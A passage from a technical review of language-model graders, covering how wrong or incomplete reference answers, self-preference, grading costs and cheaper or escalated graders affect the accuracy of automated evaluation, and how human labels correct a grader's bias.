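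A poorly informed grader's errors become more serious when a system revises its answers in response. Kumar and colleagues tested this on tasks with explicit constraints, such as a required format. The original answers met 84% of the constraints. Revised answers met 70% when the system used reports from a grader that could not see the task, and 87% when it was told to revise without a report. In a question-answering version, the grader saw the question but not the source, and the revised answers were again worse than the originals. Developers who use a grader's reports to revise answers should first make sure that the grader receives the same documents as the system.

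### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues used MT-Bench questions that came with 40 references written by GPT-4, and 15 of these references had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. The researchers tested the effect of errors in their own references by having people edit each one so that it led to a different result. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' kappa was 0.69 with the original references and 0.21 with the altered ones. Kappa was 0.50 with a randomly chosen reference for another question, so an irrelevant reference did less harm than a slightly wrong one.

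A grader given a wrong reference can follow it and reject correct answers, or disregard it and rely on what the grader learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied the second behavior with 13 graders and four sets of short factual questions. For each question they had a true and a false reference and wrote a one-sentence answer to match each. The grader should accept an answer that matches the supplied reference, whether that reference is true or false, and reject any other answer.

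In the "random swap" version, the false reference was the answer to another question. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the tiger Shere Khan was replaced with the actor Bing Russell. In the "plausible swap" version, GPT-5 wrote a more believable false reference, such as one stating that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The table shows how often the graders gave the expected verdict on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, before and after a random swap.

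| Grader | True reference | Random false reference | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 41.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
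| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, close to chance, because it rejected nearly everything. It accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the false reference and correctly rejected 85.5% of the true answers that contradicted it. Qwen 2.5 72B instead accepted 77% of the true answers despite the reference. Plausible errors had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-4o's score from 99.1% to 77.1%.

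Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness affects all the graders and does not disappear with scale, but their results support this only for the models that do not reason at length before answering. Among those, size has no consistent effect, since the larger Llama 3.1 does somewhat better than the smaller one and the larger Qwen models do worse. Of the two reasoning versions of Qwen3, however, the larger falls about a third as much as the smaller on SciQ, and it also falls less on the other three question sets. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, never fell by more than 2.8 points, so the weakness is not a permanent feature of model graders. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so we cannot tell whether scale or training made the difference.

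Prompting helped GPT-4o much less. An instruction to rely solely on the reference reduced its fall on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to write out its reasoning reduced the fall for plausible errors but increased it to 66.2 points for random ones. Lee and colleagues examined 50 cases in which this instruction had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

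### Is overriding the reference always a fault?

Newer graders mostly follow the reference, which is a problem when the reference is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Three people had already marked the same answers. In one condition, the researchers altered the official solution, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying the result by ten.

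When the graders had no solution, their average mark differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the marks available. The difference was 8.3% with the correct solution and 31.6% with the false one. With the false solution, the five graders withheld between 29% and 60% of the marks for the 652 answers to which people had given full marks.

Yeadon and colleagues count this deference as a failure, while Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when the grader does not defer. Both positions are reasonable because the two studies assume different purposes. If the test-set author has defined what counts as correct, a grader that overrides that definition is at fault. For example, if a retailer tests its chatbot on its 90-day return policy, a grader that rejects "90 days" because most shops allow 30 makes the test useless. The grader should also defer when a fact has changed since its training, as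 the Eiffel Tower's height did in 2022.

If the score is meant only to measure whether answers are true, a justified override makes it more accurate. Krumdick and colleagues found a few cases where a grader identified an altered reference as wrong and correctly accepted the answer. Lee and colleagues found that overrides were more common for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, where a grader's knowledge is more likely to be out of date. This makes overriding somewhat less dangerous than the SciQ figures suggest. But overriding does not dependably catch honest mistakes in references. Even GPT-4o, which often overrode absurd references, accepted 60.5% of the SciQ answers that matched a plausible but false reference.

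The main problem with an override is that it goes unnoticed, so the final score mixes answers that the grader compared with the reference and answers that it judged from memory. It would be better to ask the grader for two outputs, a verdict that strictly follows the reference and a separate warning if the reference looks wrong. An author without training in the field could then take a short list of warnings to an expert.

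### When the reference is incomplete

A reference can also be true but leave out other correct answers, as the brief official replies on fire safety did. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a grader that compared each of 624 short factual answers with a list of references. The grader accepted only 5 wrong answers but rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the list was incomplete.

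Such errors can lead a developer to make a working system worse. Feng and colleagues had models state their confidence in their answers, then used exact match to choose a formula for adjusting that confidence. Exact match marked 42% of the correct answers in the test as wrong, which biased the choice towards formulas that lowered confidence in them. If the system had withheld every answer with an adjusted confidence below 80%, the chosen formulas would have removed 57 correct answers per 100 and only 8 wrong ones. The test had only 141 answers, and in a repeat with new questions the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

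Their remedy, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference and looks for other evidence if there is no match. It works as follows:

1. A model searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short factual note. The answer cannot influence the search, and the same note serves for every answer to that question.
2. The grader receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with a few fixed options.
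3. A program turns the form into a score. A match with a reference earns 1. Otherwise the answer earns 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note is silent, the grader's own knowledge decides, with 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect".
4. A false statement about the very thing asked cuts the score to a quarter. The grader's overall estimate that the answer is correct then makes up 10% of the final score.

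Feng and colleagues finalized the design before testing it on new answers from the collection behind *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. Two annotators looked up the facts without seeing the references. They judged that about 30% of the answers originally labelled wrong were factually correct, and that only about 4% of those labelled right were false. A match with the reference was therefore much better evidence that an answer was correct than a mismatch was that it was wrong.

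On the 384 usable answers, FactForm withheld 8.2% of the credit that correct answers deserved, compared with 19.8% for the best grader that used only the references. But it gave wrong answers 7.3% of full credit on average, compared with 2.7% for the other grader. The average of the two error rates fell from 11.2% to 7.7%. Removing the Wikipedia note raised that average to only 8.7%, so most of the improvement came from the form and from letting the grader use its own knowledge.

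FactForm's advantage depends on the references and the grader. For answers that the original labels marked correct, simple comparison with the references was more accurate than FactForm. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grader, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the simpler methods. Wikipedia would also be little help to someone testing a system on hospital protocols or unpublished contracts, who would need to supply another trustworthy source.

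The physics study shows that even a correct solution can make a grader stricter. Yeadon and colleagues looked for answers on which all five graders agreed and completely contradicted the human mark. Without the solution, all five gave full marks to 13 wrong answers and zero to 9 correct ones. With the solution, they gave full marks to 2 wrong answers and zero to 12 correct ones.

One wrong answer put the force on the bottom of a swimming pool at 4.2 million newtons. The solution gave 28 million because it included air pressure on the water. The wrong figure had suitable units and looked plausible, so a grader without the solution could easily miss the error. The graders were too strict about other answers. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote that a 100-metre football pitch is 9.361 yards longer than a 100-yard one, which the solution rounded to 9.4. In another, it gave a reasonable estimate of how many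 books fit in a library, but the estimate differed from the one in the solution.

A rise from 9 to 12 could easily be chance. The 652 answers with full human marks provide weak evidence in the same direction, as the graders' average error on them rose only slightly, from 7.9% of the available marks without the solution to 8.4% with it. The overall improvement from the solution therefore came from the answers that deserved less than full marks. An author can probably avoid some of the strict errors by including a tolerance or a list of acceptable alternatives in the reference.

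Giving the grader a reference answer does not work for some tasks because they have too many good answers. Kumar and colleagues tested a grader of news summaries with and without the article, and with and without a correct reference summary written by someone else. The article alone made the grader's complaints about other summaries more precise, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. With only the reference, the grader did about as well as with neither. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

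Yeadon and colleagues had language models grade physics essays with the course's marking guidance, then added sample essays with their human marks. The samples reduced the average error from about 13 marks out of 100 to about 3, but the correlation with the human ranking stayed near zero. The graders had learned what marks people usually give without learning which essays people preferred. Those preferences would have been hard to learn, because the human markers' own rankings hardly correlated with one another. A team that calibrates a grader with examples should therefore check its ranking as well as its average error.

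### Planted errors and self-preference

Graders may favour their own answers or those of their model family, a tendency called self-preference. This matters because developers often use the same model to write and grade answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was especially large when the grader had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference, and smaller when it had an expert's reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when graders had references.

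This gap could arise without favouritism. A model grades badly on the questions it gets wrong, whoever wrote the answer. All of its own wrong answers are to such questions, but only some of other models' wrong answers are, so a grader with no preference for its own work would still miss more errors in its own answers.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing several graders on the same answer. For each question, Selvam and Ghosh changed one important fact in the source passages. For example, they changed a reported 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in 2024 to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. The same three models then graded every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed. The main analysis covers 275 questions.

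For each answer, the researchers computed

Δ = Y<sub>own</sub> − ½ (Y<sub>1</sub> + Y<sub>2</sub>),

where Y is 1 if a grader flags an error and 0 if it does not, "own" is the model that wrote the answer, and 1 and 2 are the other two models. If Δ is negative on average, models flag their own answers less often than the others do. The average over all three models matters most. Gemini flagged more planted errors than the other two graders no matter which model had written the answer, so its own Δ was positive (+6.0 points) while those of GPT and Grok were negative. Such differences in general strictness largely cancel in the overall average.

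For answers that repeated the planted error, the average was −0.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7), so the graders showed no clear tendency to miss planted errors in their own answers. For answers that avoided the error, the average was −4.3 points (95% confidence interval −6.6 to −2.0). Many of the answers that avoided the error were refusals or remarks that the passages contradicted one another.

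Selvam and Ghosh warn against interpreting the 4.3 points as leniency. The graders had to flag any mistake, and an answer without the planted error can still contain a different one. When people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, they confirmed none. Some flags had caught a different error, some involved a wrong label for the planted error, and a few remained unclear.

However, this review does not completely rule out self-preference. If most of the extra flags that other models raise are justified, a grader that raises fewer flags on its own answers may be overlooking real mistakes. The effect would still be small compared with the damage from a missing reference. For a team that can supply trustworthy passages or references, checking those texts is probably more urgent than switching to a grader from another company.

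Even with the original passages, the graders missed about 15% of the answers that plainly adopted the planted error. They may have understood the error in fewer than the other 85%, because any flag counted as a success, whatever the reason for it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examined graders' reasons for flagging a related fault, reliance on a clause that was no longer in force. Given both the old and new versions, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters flagged 62% of the faulty cases and a Gemma model flagged 76%. These rates fell to 33% and 24% when the grader also had to identify the clause and explain that it had been replaced. The program that checked these explanations agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But both models also flagged many correct answers, which suggests that a good part of their apparent success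 came from flagging too readily.

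## What grading costs and whether a larger grader is worth it

Providers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, and a token that the model writes costs several times as much as one that it reads. The bill for grading a test is

cost = Q × V × R × G × K × (T<sub>in</sub> × p<sub>in</sub> + T<sub>out</sub> × p<sub>out</sub>),

where Q is the number of questions, V the number of system versions under test, R the number of times each answer is graded, G the number of graders and K the number of calls a grader needs per answer. T<sub>in</sub> and T<sub>out</sub> are the tokens that the grader reads and writes in one call, and p<sub>in</sub> and p<sub>out</sub> are the prices per token.

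Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, give typical figures from Dell's technical support. Their grader reads the conversation, the details of the customer's case, the retrieved passages and the assistant's answer. It returns eight scores with short reasons in a single call, which takes about 3,000 input and 400 output tokens. At the prices they give for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, $3 and $12 per million tokens, one call costs

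3,000 × $0.000003 + 400 × $0.000012 = $0.0138.

Their 469 test turns therefore cost about $6.50. The paper reports $6.60 because it rounds the price of a call to $0.014. The prices it uses may also be too high, since the price tracker UsagePricing (2026) listed GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8 in March 2026. At those prices, the total would be $4.30.

A team developing a system needs many more calls. Suppose it has 500 questions and four versions of the system, grades each answer three times, and uses two prompt orders each time to cancel position effects. That makes 500 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 12,000 calls, or about $166 at the paper's prices. The cost is proportional to each factor, so doubling the number of questions, versions, repeats and graders together would make it 16 times as large.

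### Claims and pairs

Checking an answer claim by claim raises K, the number of calls per answer. If the answer contains ten claims and each check is a separate call with 3,000 input and 400 output tokens, the 12,000 calls become 120,000 and the bill rises to $1,656. A verdict on one claim can be much shorter, however. With n claims and t output tokens per claim, the two ways of checking an answer cost

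separate calls: n × (T<sub>in</sub> × p<sub>in</sub> + t × p<sub>out</sub>)

one combined call: T<sub>in</sub> × p<sub>in</sub> + n × t × p<sub>out</sub>.

The first formula includes the cost of the passages n times, and the second includes it once. With ten claims and 40 output tokens for each, separate calls cost $1,138 over the whole test and combined calls cost $166. Neither total includes the extra call that splits the answer into claims.

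Combining criteria in one call saves less in practice than the formula predicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models judge about 1,000 texts on an average of five criteria each, once with a separate call for every criterion and once with all the criteria in one call. Combining the calls cut the bill for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash by about 45%, while the formula predicts a saving of over 70% with 40-token verdicts. Gemini still generated reasoning about each criterion and an explanation of each verdict, and this output made up more than half of its bill.

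Pairwise comparison becomes expensive faster than any other method. With m versions, the grader must compare m(m − 1)/2 pairs in both orders, which takes m(m − 1) calls per question. That is 12 calls for four versions and 380 for 20. At $0.0138 a call, grading 500 questions would cost $83 for four versions and $2,622 for 20, but the true costs would be higher because each prompt contains two answers. Grading the same 20 versions one at a time, with one call per answer, would cost $138.

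A team can instead compare every version with one fixed baseline, which takes 2(m − 1) calls per question. However, two versions that both beat the baseline easily may then be hard to tell apart. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution for search results. A grader scores ten documents in one call, and the scores give a preference for each of the 45 possible pairs. A statistical model then combines the preferences from many calls into a ranking. The method should also work for answers, though it was tested only on documents.

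Preferences among candidates for one question do not show whether any of them is good. Schmidt and colleagues compared the average score of each query's documents with the average human grade and found a correlation of only 0.538. It rose to 0.795 when the grader also answered five yes/no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. A team that needs to know how good its best version is would have to pay for these absolute judgments as well.

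### Prices in late 2026

The price of a grader now depends mostly on which model it is. OpenAI released its small model GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 at half its predecessor's price or less, as Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). OpenAI lists Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40, according to the price tracker ModelIndex in *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Astra therefore costs 80 times as much as Luna for the same text.

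Current models also reason before they answer, and providers bill the reasoning as output even though the user may never see it. Rao and Callison-Burch's figures imply about 90 reasoning tokens per verdict for GPT-5.6 Luna, 680 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 810 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table applies a low and a high reasoning-token figure to the 12,000-call example. In the last column, each of the ten claim checks uses 3,000 input tokens and 40 output tokens, plus reasoning.

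| Grader | No reasoning | 90 reasoning tokens per call | 800 reasoning tokens per call | Ten separate claim checks, 800 reasoning tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $6.00 | $6.50 | $10.80 | $86 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $480 | $523 | $864 | $6,912 |

With Luna, ten claim checks per answer cost about half as much as a single verdict at GPT-4.1 prices. With Astra, long reasoning costs more than reading the passages. The Astra figures are estimates, because the reasoning token counts come from other models and because OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Cost also depends on the reasoning effort setting. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised it to high, Gemini's cost roughly doubled and Luna's rose by about a quarter.

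OpenAI charges half price for requests sent in batches, which lowers the earlier GPT-6 Astra's prices from $10 and $50 to $5 and $25. Few tests need an immediate verdict, so most teams can wait for a batch to finish.

The second discount is for text that the provider has recently processed and stored. With GPT-6 Luna, stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, although storing it costs 25% extra. If ten claim checks share the same 3,000 tokens of instructions and passages, and the claim comes at the end of the prompt, the input for one answer costs about $0.0006 instead of $0.0030. But teams should check their usage records before counting on this discount, since Gemini's showed no stored tokens when Rao and Callison-Burch used it to judge one criterion at a time.

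### What a larger grader buys

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested whether expensive graders give better marks, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwan's national examinations in subjects from chemistry to English. A strong model first read the published exam papers and extracted a rubric for each question, made up of the official answer and any marking criteria. Its high price hardly mattered because it did this only once, and cheaper models did the grading.

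GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5 each answered all the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, then had each of the same six model settings grade all eight sheets three times. That gave 8 × 6 × 3 × 24 = 3,456 verdicts. The blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers scored 99% of full marks on average.

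More reasoning effort raised Luna's answers from 79.0% to 93.4% of full marks, but changing the grader's reasoning effort moved the average mark by at most 0.6 percentage points. Among model-written answers, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and the choice of grader explained 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from particular graders marking particular answers more harshly or more leniently.

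Lin then had the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 grade every sheet. Each differed from the average of the cheap graders by 0.030 to 0.039 of full marks, about as much as each cheap grader differed from the average of the others (0.023 to 0.042). Grading with a frontier model therefore had no measurable benefit.

To find out why, Lin took parts of the rubric away. The measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

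ICC = σ²<sub>answer</sub> / (σ²<sub>answer</sub> + σ²<sub>grader</sub> + σ²<sub>rest</sub>),

where each σ² is the variance in marks that comes from one source. An ICC of 1 means that the graders are interchangeable. On the twelve questions with the most detailed rubrics, the six cheaper graders had an ICC of 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer it fell to 0.628, and marks rose by 7.4 percentage points.

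The loss varied by question. Graders still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could work out for themselves. On questions that could only be checked against the official answer, the spread between answers shrank to about a third of its previous size. Reasoning effort also began to matter. Without the official answer, Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric average by 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

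The ICC, like kappa, can be low even when graders disagree little. It was only 0.466 on six other questions, for which the examiners had published no marking criteria, yet the graders disagreed no more in absolute terms than they did elsewhere. They gave all the answers nearly the same mark, which left little variation for the ICC to attribute to the answers. Most of these questions were writing tasks, and Lin's graders never clearly separated the models' essays, even with a detailed rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to judge them.

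No person marked any of the answers, so the study shows that cheap and expensive graders agree but not that their marks are right. The blank and official sheets test only the two extremes, and if all the graders made the same mistake, they would still look perfectly reliable. The main result also rests on only nine questions, because three of the twelve in the rubric experiment were essays that had no official answer to remove.

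The title also overstates how little ability grading requires. Lin's cheapest grader was a capable commercial model of 2026, and the study tested nothing smaller. In the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 graded far better than Qwen3-14B even when both had the correct answer, and in *Judge's Verdict* agreement with people rose with size among small models before levelling off. These results suggest that, when graders have a good reference answer, larger models grade better up to roughly the level of today's cheap commercial models, with very little improvement beyond it.

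An author without reference answers has more reason to pay for a strong grader, although Opus without a reference graded the solar-cell answers worse than the small models did with a reference. In the 12,000-call example, Astra costs roughly $850 more than Luna. At $100 an hour, that would pay an expert for eight or nine hours, enough time to write about one reference answer an hour if the questions are as hard as the financial ones in *No Free Labels*.

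Lin's results also suggest that each answer can be graded once instead of three times, which would cut the cost of the $166 example to $55. When a grader marked the same answer again, it gave exactly the same mark 73% of the time, and averaging three passes changed none of the main results. Adding graders didn't help on average either, since the ICC was 0.923 with two graders and 0.922 with six. A second grader from another model family is still a cheap precaution in case the first was a bad choice.

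### Small graders

A model with a few billion parameters can run on a company's own computers, which avoids a provider's charges and keeps confidential documents in-house. In *Little Brains, Big Feats*, Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026) tested twelve graders on Russian questions from encyclopedia articles and conference talks. Their measure, F1, combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the grader accepts. Qwen3-4B scored 0.97 and Gemma-3-4B scored 0.94, while most of the larger models scored a perfect 1.00.

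The test was easy, however, because Baturova and colleagues created wrong answers by combining questions with answers and passages from unrelated datasets. A grader could reject most of them just by noticing the change of subject. A retrieval system can make much subtler mistakes, such as confusing two drug doses. The other measures already show a large gap between the two small models. Gemma's groundedness scores correlated with the average of all the graders at only 0.37, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3-4B. Gemma also gave the wrong answers an average score of 0.22 out of 1, while Qwen3-4B gave them 0.05. A team choosing a small grader should therefore test it on realistic mistakes from its own system.

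Running the model in-house also takes time. In the same study, one version of Qwen3-4B took 71 seconds to write an average answer on a computer without a graphics processor. If each grading call took as long, 12,000 calls would take almost ten days on such a machine.

Ruangtanusak, Rungseesiripak and colleagues (2025), in *DoTA-RAG*, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the 10-billion-parameter Falcon3 as the grader to save money while developing a system for a competition. On a correctness scale from −1 to 2, Falcon3 gave an average score of 1.430 across 500 questions, and Claude gave 1.382. They describe the quality of the two graders as comparable, but they report only averages, not agreement on individual answers. Falcon3 had also written the answers it graded, and it scored them slightly higher than Claude did on both correctness and groundedness.

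A cheaper grader can also change which differences are statistically significant. Chhabra and colleagues repeated their comparison of two support assistants with Llama 3.3 70B as the grader. Both graders gave higher scores to the same assistant. On short questions, the gap between the assistants was only 0.015 points out of 1 with GPT-4 as the grader, which could easily be chance, but it was a statistically significant 0.058 with Llama. A team that used only Llama would have been much more confident in its choice, and the study doesn't show which grader was right.

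### Trained checkers and decision models

Some graders, such as the support checkers from Gao and colleagues and from Vectara, are classifiers trained for a single task. They don't write explanations, so almost all of their cost comes from processing the input. But they check only whether the sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true.

Training a classifier takes many human labels. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each search topic to decide which documents were relevant. Training took 13 seconds on a graphics processor, but with 16 labels per topic the classifiers accepted far too many documents. In one news collection, 3.5% of the documents were relevant, compared with more than half of the training examples. Krippendorff's alpha between the classifiers and human assessors was 0.131 there, compared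 with 0.473 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 given the same 16 labels. The classifiers did much better in earlier research that used 64 to 256 labels per topic.

A decision model is a more flexible kind of classifier. It reads a text, a question about it and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three inexpensive language models. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, which people had already labelled. The texts included chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots, essays by language learners and short dialogues.

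| Grader | Cost of all 5,003 verdicts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | 16 minutes |

The language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev and 18 to 357 times as much as the Decider, depending on the model and on whether it judged the criteria together. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the accuracy of each decision model with that of every language model on every dataset, making 27 comparisons per decision model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four, while the Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. The results changed little with more expensive language models from the same three companies. Against those, Jev was significantly more accurate in two comparisons and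 significantly less accurate in four.

This is good evidence that decision models can replace cheap language models, but on some of the tasks none of them did well. On the learners' essays, Jev gave the same mark as the human raters 13% of the time and Luna 14%, largely because both were too strict. The Decider reached 47%, close to the 51% agreement among the human raters. For general chatbot replies, making the same guess every time matched people more often (60.0%) than Jev or any of the three language models did. The Decider reached 63.1%, but its training data included human labels from that collection.

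None of these datasets tests how well models grade retrieval-augmented answers against references. Lin's results suggest that this would be easier, so decision models might do well at it, but that still needs to be measured.

Huge cost ratios also matter less when the totals are small. Jev charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so the 12,000-call example would cost about $1.50 with Jev and $6.50 with GPT-6 Luna. Few teams would accept even a slightly worse test to save $5. The difference does matter to a company that checks every answer its system gives to customers. A million calls of the same size would cost about $126 with Jev, $545 with Luna and $72,000 with Astra at 800 reasoning tokens per call.

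### Graders written as programs

A language model can also write a program that does the grading, so that the team pays for the model once per question instead of once per answer. Agichtein and colleagues tested this on search results. For each topic, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three short Python programs, and the final grade was the average of their grades, rounded down. For the question of when the Salvation Army was founded, one program looks for the organisation's name and for a sentence that combines a word like "founded" with 1865 or 1878. The programs run in under a second and give the same result every time, and a person can read which rules decided a grade.

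Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic. If F is this fixed cost and c is the cost of grading one document with a language model, the programs become cheaper after F/c documents. Compared with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 documents per call, they became cheaper after about 200 to 350 documents.

The programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Sonnet did on four collections of short web passages. On medical articles about COVID-19, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.508 for the programs and 0.679 for Sonnet. The programs also did worse than Sonnet on news articles and on one more set of web passages. Their typical mistake was to miss unexpected wording. For the query "what is cold bridging", all three programs rejected a passage explaining that heat and cold travel across anything in a wall that isn't insulation, because it never used a phrase such as "thermal bridge".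 Exact match has the same weakness to a greater degree.

This approach will rarely save money when testing answers. At Luna's $0.0005 a call, the programs would have to replace roughly 300 to 900 calls per question to cover their cost, and the 12,000-call example has only 24 per question. A general program that compares numbers, dates and names by fixed rules, like the one in the retail study, is a better investment because a team has to write it only once.

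### Passing doubtful answers to a stronger grader

A team can let a cheap grader handle every answer and send only the uncertain ones to an expensive grader. If the share d goes to the second grader, the average cost per answer is

c<sub>cheap</sub> + d × c<sub>strong</sub>.

With Luna first and Astra for the least certain 20%, the 12,000-call example would cost about $179 instead of $864. The accuracy changes by

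(share of answers where Astra corrects Luna) − (share where Astra replaces a right verdict with a wrong one),

counting only the answers that Astra sees. Escalation therefore needs a first grader that is unsure when it is wrong and a second grader that is right in those same cases.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, studied this method for answering questions rather than grading answers. Across eight models and five sets of questions, two-model systems were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

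Bouchard used simulated confidence scores to find out why. When a score showed only whether the current model was right, and did so very reliably, a third model improved accuracy on four of the five question sets. The improvement disappeared when the score also reflected how hard the question was for all the models. The first model then sent the later models many questions that they also got wrong.

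Graders seem unusually prone to this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev had been especially confident with the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's wrong answer. About 50% would have done so if the models had made their errors independently, even allowing for their shared tendency to be strict. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected rate of about 48%.

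When the first grader is confidently wrong, the answer never goes to the second grader, which would usually have made the same error anyway. With Jev as the first grader, escalation improved on the best single grader by at most 1.5 points and did worse on six of the nine datasets. But on seven datasets, combining Jev with a language model matched the best language model's accuracy for less than half the cost.

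These results do not contradict Bouchard's larger gains, because the baselines differ. Bouchard compared each pair of models with the best single model at the same budget, which may be weak when the budget is small. Rao and Callison-Burch used the best single grader at any price as their baseline.

Escalation can make verdicts less accurate. On the learners' essays, Gemini was right in only 9.4% of the cases the Decider got wrong and 52.8% of those it got right. If these rates also hold for the uncertain cases, handing them to Gemini would improve accuracy only if the Decider was wrong on more than 83% of them. The Decider was wrong on about 53% of the essay verdicts overall, and its confidence was almost no help in identifying which ones. Before paying for a second grader, a team should test it on a few dozen of the first grader's known errors and count how many it corrects.

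A larger grader is also little help when it lacks the same fact as the smaller one. If neither model has the information that the Eiffel Tower gained six metres in 2022, sending the answer from Luna to Astra only adds to the bill. A doubtful answer is better sent to a grader that has new information, such as a reference answer, a newer document or a domain expert's note on that question.

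## How many human labels a model grader can replace

Grading 10,000 answers with GPT-6 Luna costs about $5, but grading more answers cannot fully make up for an unreliable grader, because it reduces random error and leaves the grader's bias unchanged. Removing the bias takes human labels, and fewer are needed with a better grader.

### Why a larger test does not help

On the South Korean fire-safety questions, the grader accepted 62.1% of the answers and people accepted 72.0%. A team with only the grader could keep adding questions of the same kind and compute the usual 95% interval for the share p of n answers accepted, which is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

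| Answers graded | 95% interval around the grader's score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52.6% to 71.6% |
| 1,000 | 59.1% to 65.1% |
| 10,000 | 61.1% to 63.1% |

With 10,000 answers, the score has a margin of error of one point but is still ten points too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated tests of 1,000 answers with a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Confidence intervals that weren't corrected for the grader's errors almost never contained the true accuracy, except where the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

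A model grader that usually agrees with human labels can still rank systems in the wrong order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a grader with agreement r can be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction, and by different amounts for different systems. At 88.3% agreement, only systems more than 23.4 points apart are certain to be ranked correctly.

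### Correcting the score with the grader's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. It needs two rates, both measured on answers that people have labelled. Sensitivity, q<sub>1</sub>, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity, q<sub>0</sub>, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. With θ for the true accuracy, the earlier formula for a grader's expected score becomes

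p = θ × q<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ) × (1 − q<sub>0</sub>),

and solving for θ gives

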